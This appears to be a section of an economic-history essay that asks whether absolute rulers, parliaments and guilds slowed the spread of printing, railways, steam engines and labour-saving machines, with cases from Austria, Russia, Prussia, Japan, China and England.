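European rulers feared print as well. The Catholic Church published a list of forbidden books in 1559, and the French authorities executed publishers of Protestant works. The English Crown gave the Stationers' Company, a guild, a near-monopoly on printing. Even the Habsburgs, known for strict censorship, licensed presses instead of excluding them. Coşgel and colleagues argue that European kings could allow printing because they had come to depend less on the Church for their legitimacy, and because the universities had already created a book trade outside the monasteries.

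Limits on rulers do not explain why presses arrived so quickly. By 1480, two centuries before the English settlement of 1689, there were presses in kingdoms, self-governing cities and the pope's capital. Competition among states is a better explanation. A printer needed only one willing ruler, and if he lost his licence in one state, he could move to the next and smuggle his books back. Francis I of France banned all printing in January 1535, after Protestants put up posters attacking the Mass, but he suspended the ban within six weeks.

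Competition between states alone doesn't explain the Ottoman delay, though, because rival states could keep a technology available without creating customers for it. Printers in Rome, outside the sultan's reach, had Arabic type, and Murad III protected merchants who brought books printed in it into his empire.

Limits on the ruler mattered more for how widely printing spread within a country, and only when the people who imposed them wanted a freer book trade. The English Parliament introduced its own book licensing in 1643, while it was fighting the king. In 1695 the Commons let the licensing law lapse, partly because members disliked the Stationers' Company's monopoly. The law had confined printing to London, York, Oxford and Cambridge, and a printer opened a press in Bristol the year it lapsed.

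## Did absolute monarchs keep out steam engines and railways?

Refusing the printing press did the sultans little harm if few of their subjects wanted printed books. Refusing steam engines and railways was more dangerous, because neighbours who used them grew richer and could move troops faster. Austria, Russia, Prussia, Japan and China all made their first decisions about railways when no national parliament could overrule the ruler. Prussia and Japan then built quickly, Austria more slowly and Russia late, while Chinese officials tore up the country's first line. The lack of a parliament therefore can't explain why the five countries behaved so differently.

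### The fear of revolution by rail

Acemoglu and Robinson make Austria and Russia their main examples of political losers, rulers who block a technology because it threatens their hold on power. They quote the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who wrote in 1970 that the Austrian state had come to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". Both countries' rulers had reason to fear revolution. French revolutionaries had executed Marie Antoinette, the aunt of Francis I of Austria. Francis, who reigned until 1835, turned down a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Nicholas I of Russia came to the throne in 1825 during a revolt of army officers. His finance minister complained that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel".

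Francis was suspicious of industry in general. He wanted to ban new factories in Vienna until his officials talked him out of it (Wegner 2014, *An Analytical Narrative of Capitalist Transformation*).

The fear was real, but it did not keep railways out for long. In 1824 Francis's government licensed a horse-drawn railway from Budweis in Bohemia to Linz on the Danube. Francis died in March 1835, and a year later his son Ferdinand gave the banker Salomon Rothschild a fifty-year licence for a steam railway north from Vienna. The first stretch of this line, the Nordbahn, opened in November 1837. The constitution had not changed, and Francis's chancellor, Prince Metternich, was still in office. In 1841 the government decided to build the main lines itself, and its trains reached Prague in 1845.

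Fear of revolution can therefore explain only a short delay in Austria. The Nordbahn opened seven years after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway and a year before Prussia's first steam line. By 1850 the Austrian half of the monarchy had about 80 km of railway per million people. France, whose kings had governed with a parliament since 1814, had about the same, and the German states had about twice as much.

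Acemoglu and Robinson explain Austria's slow railway building as the emperor's choice, but Wegner thinks the crown was too weak to override local economic interests, especially where nobles had money at stake or came from one of the empire's non-German peoples. French kings were similarly unable to force a canal through Provence. Wegner offers little direct evidence about railways, and the state lines of the 1840s suggest that the crown could build when it wanted to.

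Russia is a better case for Acemoglu and Robinson, although they overstate it. They write that the country built only one railway in Nicholas's thirty-year reign. It built at least three, counting Russian Poland:

- The Tsarskoye Selo line, about 25 km long, opened in 1837 and took passengers from St Petersburg to the tsar's summer palace.
- A line from Warsaw reached the Austrian border in 1848.
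- The St Petersburg to Moscow railway, about 650 km long, opened in 1851.

Nicholas ordered the Moscow line in 1842 over his finance minister's objections, and the state paid for it. He wanted to move troops quickly. Railways could also help an emperor defeat a revolution. In 1849 Russian soldiers travelled by train to help the Habsburgs put one down in Hungary.

Even so, Russia had less than 10 km of railway per million people in 1850, far below Austria. Fear may have been part of the reason. But most Russians were poor, many were serfs, and distances were enormous, so railways would have been less profitable there under any government.

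Policy changed after Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856. The new tsar, Alexander II, freed the serfs and began building railways on a large scale. The network grew from about 1,600 km in 1860 to more than 10,000 km in 1870, although Russia had no parliament until 1906. The timing fits Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation that the foreign threat drove the change, but Nicholas had died in 1855, so the change of ruler may also explain it.

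Alexander's government also attracted foreign investors, which counts against the theory that investors need a parliament to protect them. In 1857 it chartered a railway company and guaranteed its shareholders a return of 5%. Russian law could not have forced the tsar to pay. But his reputation seems to have been enough to reassure investors, because he needed to keep borrowing abroad and a default would have made that difficult.

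### What the revolution of 1848 changed in Austria

If Austria's old regime had been holding industry back, output should have grown faster after the regime fell. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that Austria did industrialise rapidly once the revolution of 1848 had weakened the political barriers. But the economic historian John Komlos, who reconstructed the monarchy's industrial and mining output year by year in 1983, found no noticeable change of trend in the middle of the century.

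Tomas Cvrcek, in *Was the Industrial Revolution censored in Austria before 1848?*, repeated the check on a much larger scale. He collected 259 yearly series from 1815 to 1875, covering output, prices, wages, schools, periodicals and voluntary associations. For each series, he asked whether the level or trend changed in 1848, which year best fit a single break, and where the breaks would fall if he allowed up to five.

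The economic series show little sign of a take-off. Eight of the ten output series have a break close to 1848 if the test allows five breaks, but the one in Hungarian industry marks the start of a slump. The one in coal mining disappears when Cvrcek uses the growth rate instead of the tonnage. For industrial output in the Austrian half of the monarchy, the best single break is in 1862.

Technical schools and the press look very different. The table shows how much larger each series was in 1857–59 than in 1845–47.

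| Series | Growth between the two periods |
|---|---|
| Industrial output, Austrian half | 1.4 times |
| Iron output, Austrian half | 1.9 times |
| Elementary school enrolment rate, Bohemia | 1.0 times |
| Students at polytechnics | 1.2 times |
| Students at technical secondary schools | 6.0 times |
| Issues of all periodicals | 2.8 times |
| Issues of scientific and technical periodicals | 3.0 times |

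The technical secondary schools, called *Realschulen*, departed sharply from their earlier growth trend in 1849–50, and nearly every part of the periodical press did so between 1847 and 1849. Cvrcek left out the many newspapers that appeared in 1848 and soon folded, so the press figures reflect a lasting change.

Specific laws explain the timing. Before 1848, a censor had to approve every book and periodical before publication. In 1830, Bohemia had five censors for almost four million people. They were supposed to be lenient with scholarship, but works that only compiled existing knowledge did not qualify, so a technical manual could get the same scrutiny as a popular novel. The 1848 revolution immediately abolished censorship. The press law of 1852 brought back heavy controls on political newspapers, but the authorities now punished offences after publication, the law listed those offences,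 and publishers could in principle appeal.

A reform of 1849 extended the *Realschule* from two or three years to six. Final-year students learned about machines, including steam engines, pumps and sawmills. Cvrcek estimates that these schools produced about 3,270 graduates between 1849 and 1860, more than in the previous thirty-three years combined.

None of this limited the emperor's power. Franz Joseph, who took the throne in December 1848, dissolved the new parliament within months, withdrew the constitution at the end of 1851 and ruled alone for most of the next decade. The courts remained a branch of his administration. Austria would score 0 by Henisz's method in both 1845 and 1855. Censorship was looser in 1855 because the emperor's government chose a looser law, and no parliament or court could have made him follow it.

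Cvrcek thinks Franz Joseph was not entirely free to choose, because the urban middle class had become too important for him to reverse these reforms. If so, the emperor faced an informal limit that the usual indices don't record. But this limit gave nobody a veto, and it did not stop him from revoking the constitution.

### Did the new schools bring steam engines?

The government counted the steam engines in the whole monarchy three times, finding 237 in 1841, 791 in 1852 and 3,792 in 1863. The total grew by about 50 engines a year in the first period and more than 270 a year in the second, but the annual growth rate rose only from about 12% to about 15%. Steam was already spreading quickly under Metternich, though from a very low level.

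Cvrcek used data from Bohemia, where an extra survey took place in 1847, to test whether technical education made a difference. He compared the number of engines in each of 209 districts with the number of *Realschule* students born there.

| Year | Engines per district | Districts with at least one engine | Students per district |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 0.4 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 1847 | 0.7 | 56 | 2.3 |
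| 1851 | 1.2 | 75 | 4.2 |
| 1863 | 5.7 | 133 | 9.9 |

The numbers of engines and students rose together, but this could be because factories with engines gave young men a reason to study. Cvrcek therefore replaced each district's actual student numbers with predictions based on how many factories and mines it had in 1841 and how close it was to the technical schools, giving more weight to large schools. A new school nearby raised the prediction for reasons that had little to do with the district's own engines. In 1863, one more student from a district that already had steam power was associated with about 0.23 more engines. In a district without steam power, one more student raised the chance of getting an engine by about 1.6 percentage points.

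The method only partly solves the problem. The prediction depends on how industrial a district was in 1841, and industrial districts would probably have bought more engines in the 1850s anyway, as railways brought them cheaper coal. Cvrcek allows for fixed differences between districts, but not for industrial districts growing faster than others.

The timing also raises doubt about whether Austria's school reforms spread steam engines. The number of engines in Bohemia grew by 9 to 10% a year from 1841 to 1847, about 15% a year from 1847 to 1851, and about 14% a year after that. Growth therefore sped up before any student could have finished the six-year course that began in 1849. The numbers before 1851 are small, and technical journals may have helped sooner than schools did. Still, the evidence that Austria opened up its schools and press is much stronger than the evidence that doing so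 spread steam engines.

If Cvrcek is even partly right, Austria's rulers slowed the spread of the steam engine, mostly by accident. They restricted books and schools to prevent unrest, and although they didn't ban the engine, this left the country short of people who could install and repair machines. Property had been fairly secure all along, with a modern civil code in force since 1812, so the usual argument about protecting investors explains little of the delay.

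### Prussia and its rivals

Prussia had no constitution before 1848 either. In both Prussia and Austria, the nobility dominated politics and kept its privileges, and the law protected property. Yet Prussia adopted steam much faster. In 1837 it had about 420 engines, nearly twice as many as the whole Habsburg monarchy had in 1841, although Prussia had less than half the population. Its kings had shown an early interest in steam. In 1785, under Frederick II, an official who had studied Watt's engines in England got a copy running at a mine near Hettstedt.

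Wegner attributes the difference between Prussia and Austria to competition with other states. Napoleon defeated both, but Prussia nearly disappeared. It lost half its territory in 1807 and owed France enormous payments. Reforming ministers such as Karl August von Hardenberg concluded that the state would not survive without a stronger economy. After 1815 Prussia was one of several dozen German states whose rulers watched one another's tax revenues closely. Austria came out of the same wars as the leading power in the German Confederation, and its emperor saw less reason to worry about industry.

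The Prussian reformers still had to win over the landowning nobles, who were lending the state money to pay Napoleon, so they struck a bargain. Peasants became legally free, but many had to give up land or pay rent to their former lords. The nobles lost their exclusive right to own estates, and by 1842 commoners held more than a third of that land, up from about 7% in 1800. The government also ended the guilds' control over trades and let people set up factories under fixed rules. *Defensive modernization in Germany and in the Habsburg Empire* (2015), the published version of Wegner's study, describes the reforms as driving a "wedge" between the interests of the monarchs and those of the nobles.

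Few Prussian nobles owned factories, so they had no industrial profits to protect and little reason to keep newcomers out. The factory owners had no political power, and the king refused when they asked for higher tariffs against British goods. In 1834 Prussia and most of its neighbours formed a customs union with some of the lowest tariffs in Europe. Many Austrian nobles, by contrast, invested in industry and banking, and they used their access to the court to keep competitors out. Austria banned imports of about 200 kinds of goods. It later reduced the number to 91, but replaced many of the bans with high tariffs.

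This reverses a common argument about veto players. Prussian industrialists could not get protection from imports, partly because they had no parliament where they could ask for it. The lack of a parliament served the country well while its ministers believed in free trade, but the industrialists would have been just as helpless under a king who disliked factories.

Wegner relies on income figures for Germany as a whole. Between 1820 and 1870 income per head rose by about 73% there (1.1% a year) and 42% in Austria (0.7% a year). But the German figures include the constitutional states of the south, and Prussia had a constitution for the last two decades of that period, so the count of steam engines from 1837 supports his argument better. That count still doesn't separate the effect of politics from that of geography, because Prussia had gained the Ruhr coalfield and much of the industrial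 Rhineland in 1815.

Acemoglu and Robinson give a different account of Prussia. They cite historians who found that Prussian officials were suspicious of railways at first, and that landowners in the east opposed factories because they feared socialism. In their view, the state began to favour industry only in the 1850s, after a new constitution had made the nobles feel secure. This may be right about the eastern provinces. But a Prussian law of 1838 already allowed railway companies to force landowners to sell their land, and by 1850 the German states had far more track than France. The nobles' new sense of security came too late to explain those lines.

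The king of Prussia was also not entirely free, even without a constitution. To reassure lenders, a law of 1820 had promised that the state would take on no new debt without the consent of a national assembly, which did not yet exist. When Frederick William IV wanted to borrow for a railway from Berlin to Königsberg, he had to summon an assembly. Many of the deputies wanted the railway, but in 1847 the assembly rejected the loan because he would not agree to let it meet regularly. Work on the line stopped and resumed only after the 1848 revolution. The damage was limited because private companies had built most of Prussia's other lines without needing a state loan.

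### Why Japan built and China refused

Comin and Hobijn illustrate their argument about older technologies with railways in six countries. They expect people who earn their living from canals and rivers to delay railways only under autocratic governments, which are easier to lobby.

| | Busy canals and rivers | Few canals or navigable rivers |
|---|---|---|
| More autocratic | China: slow | Japan, Portugal, Spain before 1875: fast |
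| More democratic | Belgium: fast | Switzerland: fast |

China was the only country with both autocracy and canals, and the only one that was slow to build railways. By 1899 it had 829 km of railway, a length Japan had reached ten years earlier, Portugal 37 years earlier and Spain 45 years earlier. Comin and Hobijn blame the delay on the owners of Chinese junks and the officials who profited when boats carried the government's tax rice. Opponents blew up bridges. Officials refused permits, or granted them only for difficult ground, and insisted that builders use Chinese materials.

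Total kilometres of track understate China's delay, because China was about 25 times the size of Japan and had about nine times as many people. Its 829 km came to roughly 2 km per million inhabitants, a level Japan had passed by 1877. Per person, China was therefore more than twenty years behind Japan, rather than ten. China was also much further behind Portugal than the totals suggest, since Portugal's network was nearly three times as long on about a hundredth of the land.

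The choice of countries is harder to defend. Comin and Hobijn classify them by their combined Polity scores, which measure much more than limits on the ruler. Portugal's average of −5.6 is close to China's −6, but Portugal had a constitution and an elected chamber and China had neither. Japan scores 1 from 1867, well above China, although its first parliament did not meet until 1890. Six countries are also very few to compare across four categories, especially when one category contains only China.

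The explanation based on canals has gaps too. Japan had few inland waterways, but it had a large fleet of coastal ships that carried rice and other heavy goods, so railways threatened shippers' income there as well. In China, the Yellow River changed course in 1855 and cut the Grand Canal, the main route for tax rice. Most of the rice sent north after that went by sea, so the canal lobby was losing its business well before the main fights over railways.

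Fear of foreigners was at least as important. In 1876 British merchants opened a short railway from Shanghai to Wusong without the Qing government's permission. Officials bought it the next year and tore it up. Many of them believed railways would open the interior to foreign traders and armies. In 1881 a Chinese coal company got approval for a line near Tianjin by promising that mules would pull the wagons. Its English engineer then built a locomotive from spare parts.

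Japan's rulers drew the opposite conclusion from a similar threat. An American fleet sailed into Tokyo Bay in 1853 and forced the country to open its ports. Acemoglu and Robinson regard the reforms that followed as a clear case of modernising for defence. The government that took power in 1868 in the name of the Meiji emperor raised a loan in London and opened a railway from Tokyo to Yokohama in 1872. According to Comin and Hobijn, the state had built over 60% of the network by 1885. It also exempted private companies from tax on the land they used for their lines and guaranteed some of them an 8% return.

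State capacity explains more of the difference between Japan and China than foreign threats do, since China faced the worse threat. Britain had defeated it in 1842, and British and French troops occupied Beijing in 1860. Japan's Meiji government abolished the feudal domains in 1871 and replaced their dues with a national land tax, which gave it the money and authority to build railways. China's Qing government was too poor to build a network. Acemoglu and Robinson cite an estimate that it spent only 1 or 2% of national income, with three-quarters of that going to the army. The government was also too insecure to let others build one, because the dynasty came from Manchuria, many Chinese saw it as foreign, and it had barely survived a series of huge rebellions.

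China's later history supports this reading. After Japan defeated it in 1895, the Qing court accepted railways, mostly with foreign loans and foreign builders, and the country had more than 9,000 km of them by 1911. China was still an absolute monarchy for most of those years, so a change in the limits on the ruler did not cause the court's change of policy. In 1911 the government tried to take over railway companies owned by provincial investors, and protests in Sichuan grew into an uprising that helped end the dynasty a few months later. Rulers therefore had some reason to fear that railways would bring revolution, though the people in Sichuan rebelled over who would own the lines.

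### Catching up and leading

Prussia, Austria, Russia and Japan built railways or guaranteed their returns before they had working parliaments, and China followed after losing a war to a neighbour. All five were copying a technology that Britain had already made work. Gerschenkron argued in 1962 that latecomers like these needed the state to do what private investors had done in England. They lacked large banks, and the machinery had become more expensive, so the government had to provide the money.

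Hanson tests a modern version of the idea. He argues that a country far behind the leaders can grow by investing in known technologies, and that a capable state can organise this investment because it is fairly clear what to build next. At the frontier, in his account, nobody knows which technology will succeed. Officials are bad at guessing, and established firms will ask them for protection against new competitors. Checks on the ruler then become useful because they make protection harder to get.

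Hanson used data on up to 84 countries from 1960 to 2005 and measured how far each was behind the United States in output per worker. In countries at the frontier, a typical increase in checks on the ruler went with faster annual growth, by about 0.5 percentage points for capital per worker and 0.8 points for productivity. In the poorest countries the effect was close to zero. The authority of the state showed the reverse pattern. Vietnam around 1980 and Burkina Faso a few years later were about equally far behind, but Vietnam had a much longer history as a state. Hanson's estimates imply that this difference alone would make Vietnam's capital per worker grow about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than Burkina Faso's.

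The result fits Prussia and Japan well, but Hanson's main measure of state authority would overrate China. It is based on how long a territory has had its own government above the level of the tribe, and China has one of the oldest states in the world, yet its government was too weak to build a railway in the 1870s. Hanson got similar results with a second measure, built from indicators such as tax revenue and the quality of the bureaucracy, on which Qing China would probably have scored lower. His data also begin long after the railway age, when poor countries could get loans and advice from international bodies that didn't exist in 1850.

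Cvrcek reaches a similar conclusion from the case of Austria. He suggests that inventors in eighteenth-century England needed stable law because their projects were already risky enough, whereas later adopters mainly needed people who understood how the new machines worked. Neither he nor Hanson shows that limits on a ruler slow catching up. Belgium was also copying Britain, and its parliament voted in 1834 to build a national railway at public expense. The first trains ran the following year, before any ran in the five monarchies.

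## Did guilds and local assemblies use their powers to stop new machines?

Belgium's parliament used its power over money to build a railway. Württemberg, in south-west Germany, had one of the oldest and strongest parliaments on the Continent, but that parliament helped to keep the guilds in place until 1864. Guilds were associations of craftsmen or merchants with the sole right to practise a trade in their town. Prussia began abolishing its guilds in about 1808, when it had no national parliament. So it matters who holds the power to refuse, and in much of Europe the people who held it earned their living by older methods.

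### Parliaments that protected monopolies

North and Weingast expected a parliament to make better economic policy than a king for two reasons. A legislature contains many interests, so a group seeking a special favour has to win over more people. Members who own property should also want the law to protect it. Ogilvie and Carus (2014), in *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, checked both ideas against other European countries with strong assemblies.

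Of these cases, Württemberg fits the theory least well. It had no landed nobility of its own, so its parliament consisted almost entirely of businessmen from about sixty districts. The British politician Charles James Fox remarked that Europe had only two constitutions, Britain's and Württemberg's. Württemberg's parliament had the merchants and manufacturers that North and Weingast wanted, but they agreed with one another about guilds. They protected the monopolies of craftsmen, shopkeepers and trading companies along with other property, and the economy stagnated.

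In Poland-Lithuania the nobles used their power over the king to strengthen serfdom. Ogilvie and Carus note that serfdom was generally harsher where assemblies of landowners were stronger, though nobody has established that the assemblies made it harsher. Adam Smith made a similar argument about slavery in 1776. He thought a magistrate under an arbitrary government could protect a slave from his master, but in a free colony the master sat in the assembly or voted for its members.

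The Dutch Republic is weaker evidence. It had no king, merchants ran its assemblies, and its economy hardly grew after about 1670. Ogilvie and Carus partly blame business families who used the assemblies to protect their own profits. But much the same assemblies had governed for the previous century, when the Republic had the most successful economy in Europe. The Republic had also since fought long wars against England and France. Its early success and later stagnation fit Olson's theory, in which interest groups build up over time, better than any general claim about parliaments. David Stasavage has similarly found that self-governing cities at first grew faster than cities under princes and later grew more slowly.

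Broadstreet's *Do Parliaments Cause Growth?* reaches the opposite conclusion about Württemberg by comparing its towns with 293 others just outside the duchy, which belonged to 84 different states. Outside towns whose rulers faced similar limits developed much like the duchy's own, while those under more autocratic rulers did worse, as measured by size and number of markets.

Both verdicts could be right, because they depend on different comparisons. Ogilvie and Carus compare Württemberg with Prussia, a large state that could overrule its towns and also had far more coal. Most of Württemberg's neighbours were tiny, and their rulers may have been able to tax merchants heavily but not to break a guild. Counts of people and markets are also weak evidence about the use of machines.

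England's Parliament protected special interests too, but Ogilvie and Carus suggest that this did less harm partly because England had few officials to enforce the protections. Most continental states had paid local staff who could enforce a monopoly, while England had hardly any before about 1800. It collected taxes efficiently but had few people to send into workshops to stop anyone who broke a monopoly.

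### Why guild masters resisted

Guild members often believed that there was only so much work to share. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie 2014) gives a typical example from a fourteenth-century Catalan writer, who imagined a shoemaker whose new tools let him make 70 shoes a day while others made 20. The writer thought this would ruin one or two hundred other shoemakers. Guild members had also spent years learning one technique, and a new one could make that training worthless.

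Ogilvie finds that new methods tended to appear where guilds were weak. In England, the machines of the Industrial Revolution spread from Manchester, Birmingham, Leeds and other growing towns that had no guilds. In Normandy, 85% of cotton manufacturing had moved to small guild-free enclaves by 1782. Entrepreneurs in the Rhineland could escape a hostile guild by getting a factory permit from a neighboring state.

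The historian S. R. Epstein defends the guilds in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998), arguing that apprenticeship gave workers skills they could take elsewhere and that travelling craftsmen carried new techniques from town to town. Ogilvie replies that the Low Countries and England, which didn't require craftsmen to travel, were more inventive than the German lands that did. Her comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of guilds, since Manchester and Leeds also had water power and coal. But Norman cotton masters fled to the enclaves, which is hard to explain unless guild rules were costing them money.

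### The ribbon loom

An ordinary loom wove one ribbon at a time. The ribbon loom, probably a Dutch or German invention of the late sixteenth century, wove sixteen or more, and an untrained boy could keep some versions moving. Ribbon weavers across Europe asked their governments to ban it.

| Year | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1623 | Dutch national assembly | restricts the loom, and renews the restriction in 1639 and 1648 |
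| 1664 | government of the Spanish Netherlands | bans it |
| 1676 | city of Cologne | bans it |
| 1685 | Holy Roman Emperor | bans it throughout the Empire, and renews the ban in 1719 |
| 1720 | government of Saxony | bans it |
| 1765 | government of Saxony | lifts the ban and offers up to 50 thalers for each new loom |

There is also a story that the city council of Danzig had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned. It comes from an Italian book of 1636, which repeats a Danzig man's account of events about fifty years earlier, so it may well be false.

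The bans don't correlate with limits on rulers. An assembly of merchants, city councils, an emperor and a German prince all restricted the loom. All of them faced large numbers of angry weavers. Riots over a new loom broke out in Leiden in about 1621, shortly before the Dutch restriction.

Basel adopted the loom in about 1670 and gained an advantage over its French competitors, according to the Historisches Museum Basel. The city had left the Empire in 1648, so the emperor's decree didn't apply there. Guild members filled its council, but the merchants who exported ribbons strongly influenced it, and they had rural families do the weaving. Francesca Trivellato, writing on Venice in Epstein and Prak's *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (2008), found that merchants usually favoured labour-saving methods and skilled artisans usually opposed them. Two cities with equally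 powerful guilds could therefore treat the same machine differently.

A city that banned the loom on its own lost business to places like Basel, so Cologne and Augsburg pressed for a ban across the whole Empire. But the emperor had no means of searching workshops in several hundred states, and some rulers ignored him. The king of Prussia brought a ribbon loom from Holland to Charlottenburg in 1718 or 1728 and paid for its upkeep. The bans probably delayed the loom by decades in some cities but did not keep it out of Germany. Ulrich Pfister, in the same volume as Trivellato, points out that the guilds even helped it spread, because they trained the people who could work it.

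### What Elizabeth I may not have said

The best-known story of a ruler refusing a machine is about William Lee. Tradition credits him with inventing a frame for knitting stockings in 1589, and Elizabeth I supposedly refused him a patent because the machine would turn her poor subjects into beggars. Acemoglu and Robinson begin a chapter of *Why Nations Fail* (2012) with the story, and the World Bank has quoted the words attributed to her in one of its yearly reports.

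Conversable Economist's *The story of William Lee and his knitting machine* (2019) traces the words to Gravenor Henson's 1831 history of framework knitting. Henson was a trade union leader who wanted the government to protect hosiery workers. He relied on old stocking makers, including two who had begun their apprenticeships more than a century after the supposed meeting.

Even in Henson's version, the queen refuses Lee money and the exclusive right to make stockings for the whole country, but she doesn't ban anything. She adds that she might have granted him a monopoly of silk stockings, which few people wore. Members of parliament were already complaining about royal monopolies, and refusing another one helped Lee's competitors.

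No surviving document records the Crown turning down Lee's knitting frame. Costume Historian's *Framework Knitting in England to 1700* (2024) traces the first mention of Lee to a partnership agreement of June 1600. His partner, George Brooke, was executed in 1603 for plotting against James I, which probably hurt the business. In 1609 a London guild, the Weavers' Company, admitted Lee on condition that he pay £1 for every machine he set up. By 1612 he was in Rouen with a French partner. England had about 700 frames in 1669 and 8,000 or 9,000 by 1714, growth of almost 6% a year. Lee may have died disappointed, but his case is poor evidence that the Crown held the machine back.

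Unlike Elizabeth, the Venetian Republic seems to have tried to stop stocking frames from being built. By one Italian family's account, it ordered a smith from Gemona to stop building them because hand knitters were suffering. The masters who used the frames in Udine moved them across the border to Gradisca, in Austrian territory, and the people of Udine had to buy their stockings from there.

### Why Parliament sided with the machines

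The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that rulers had good reason to block machines that replaced workers, because the profits went to others and unemployed craftsmen might riot. Machines that only made workers more productive carried less risk. In Frey's account, this changed in Britain in the eighteenth century, when competition with other states had made falling behind more dangerous and Parliament represented property owners who expected to gain from industry.

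Parliament had not always sided with machine owners. In 1551 it banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the surface of woollen cloth before workers sheared it smooth. The king and both houses could each have vetoed the ban, but all three agreed to it. By 1769 Parliament had made destroying a mill punishable by death. When cloth workers collected money for lawyers to enforce the old woollen laws, Parliament suspended the laws in 1803 and repealed them in 1809, so manufacturers no longer had to fear that a court would uphold a forgotten ban.

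The Luddite attacks began in Nottinghamshire in 1811, two years after the repeal. Many of the attackers worked on stocking frames, which were descended from Lee's machine. They objected less to the frames than to employers who paid badly and used wide frames to make cheap stockings from cut pieces of cloth. In Yorkshire, skilled men who sheared cloth by hand objected more directly to the machines, because gig mills and shearing frames did their job.

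The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the troubled counties. In 1812 Parliament made breaking a stocking frame a capital crime, and in January 1813 seventeen men were hanged after trials before a special court at York. A weaker government might have given in. But the repression owed little to limits on the ruler, since any king with an army and a reason to favor machines could have done the same.

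Most members of Parliament were landowners, and Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham had no members of their own until 1832, so manufacturers did not simply control Parliament. When the two groups' interests clashed, the landowners won. In 1815 they put heavy duties on imported grain, which raised rents and made food more expensive for factory workers. Landowners could support textile machines because a weaver's lost wages cost them only a higher tax for poor relief.

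### Threshing machines and riots

Landowners who used threshing machines risked unrest in their own villages. Labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, which meant beating grain with flails to separate it from its husks. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to break the machines, and within months labourers were rioting across much of England in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing.

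In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether the machines caused the riots. They searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for threshing machines, then matched them with more than 3,000 incidents in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a machine and 13.6% of those without one.

Farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to estimate the effect, because early machines were profitable only for wheat and soil type affected how much wheat farmers grew. On average, a parish entirely on heavy clay had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.22 fewer riots than one with no heavy clay. If soil affected riots only through the machines, each recorded machine caused more than six riots.

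That figure is too high to take literally. The records contain only about 600 machines, yet rioters attacked 514 in the second half of 1830 alone, so farmers must have owned many more. If the records include one machine in ten, the effect is about 0.6 riots per machine. Soil may also have influenced riots in other ways, since wheat districts needed many workers at harvest and few in winter. Still, the simple comparison and the soil test both link machines to more riots. Caprettini and Voth also found that there were fewer riots near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work, and that machines had a stronger effect where enclosure had taken away common land.

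Local and national authorities disagreed about whether to protect threshing machines. Magistrates meeting at North Walsham in Norfolk advised farmers to stop using them. The home secretary, Lord Melbourne, then told magistrates across the country that the machines deserved the same protection as any other property. The army put down the riots, and courts sentenced 252 people to death, of whom nineteen were executed.

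Even so, the rioters partly succeeded. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that in many districts the machines did not return on the old scale for years. This qualifies Frey's argument, because farmers who feared attacks on their barns could give up a machine whatever Parliament thought of it.

### Removing the guilds by force

France removed local powers far more abruptly in parts of Germany. Its armies took the left bank of the Rhine in the 1790s, and Napoleon later controlled territory further east. The occupiers abolished guilds, ended the nobles' privileges and introduced a civil code that applied to everyone. If guilds had held industry back, the occupied areas should have grown faster afterwards.

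Daron Acemoglu, Davide Cantoni, Simon Johnson and James Robinson tested this in *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011). They argued that the French occupation was something like an experiment, because France had chosen its conquests for military reasons and not for their economic promise. Places that France had occupied and reformed urbanized faster than other parts of Germany, mostly after 1850. In *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation* (2023), Alexander Donges, Jean-Marie Meier and Rui Silva similarly found that the German counties that France occupied longest had more than twice as many patents per person as those it never occupied.

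Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, reject the argument. Acemoglu and his colleagues measured reform by how many years each change had been in force, so their measure depends heavily on the dates. Suppose one state is listed as abolishing its guilds in 1810 and another in 1845. By 1850 the first would have thirty-five more years of reform than the second. If the second had really opened its trades in 1820, the gap would be only ten years. Kopsidis and Bromley argue that with corrected dates there was little difference between the areas France controlled and the rest of Germany.

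They also point out that French rule often lasted only three to six years, a short time in which to change an economy for a century. They think coal and older industry are enough to explain the leading regions. Manufacturing was already well established in parts of the Rhineland before the French arrived.

The objection about time seems less serious than those about coal and dates, because Prussia kept the French civil code in the Rhineland after 1815. The long delay before growth sped up is another weakness, since the expansion of railways and coal mining after 1850 could also explain that growth. Patent counts don't solve the problem, because they measure inventions, and a region can use a machine for decades without patenting anything. The German evidence is consistent with guilds having delayed machines, but it can't establish that they did.

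Guilds may have caused delay, but unconstrained rulers removed many of them. Napoleon imposed his reforms on the Rhineland, and Prussian ministers imposed theirs despite protests from the people who lost by them. This fits Olson's view that defeat and occupation swept away old interest groups.

### Who could vote

Britain could adopt the new machines without an invasion because the people who lost by them had little formal power. In 1831 about 400,000 men could vote in England and Wales, out of a population of nearly 14 million. Women, who had done most of the hand spinning before machines took it over, could not vote for Parliament at all. Parliament could stop the king from acting alone, but that gave weavers and farm labourers no power over Parliament's own decisions.

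Suppose a parish has ten farmers and sixty labourers. Threshing machines would save each farmer £20 a year and cost each labourer £3 a year in winter wages, so the parish would gain £20 a year overall. If only the farmers vote, they choose the machines by ten to none. If everyone votes, the machines lose by sixty to ten unless the farmers promise to share the savings. The farmers could pay each labourer slightly more than £3 and still come out ahead, but the labourers would have to trust them to keep paying once the machines had replaced flails, which is the same commitment problem that an investor has with a king.

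Letting more people vote wouldn't necessarily have stopped the machines. By the 1830s most white men in the United States could vote, and textile machinery spread quickly there. But American workers were scarce and land was cheap, so fewer people had reason to fear the machines.

In Britain the Swing riots helped to widen the vote. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831, and the next year Parliament gave the vote to more of the middle class. Most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884, when steam engines already did most of the threshing.

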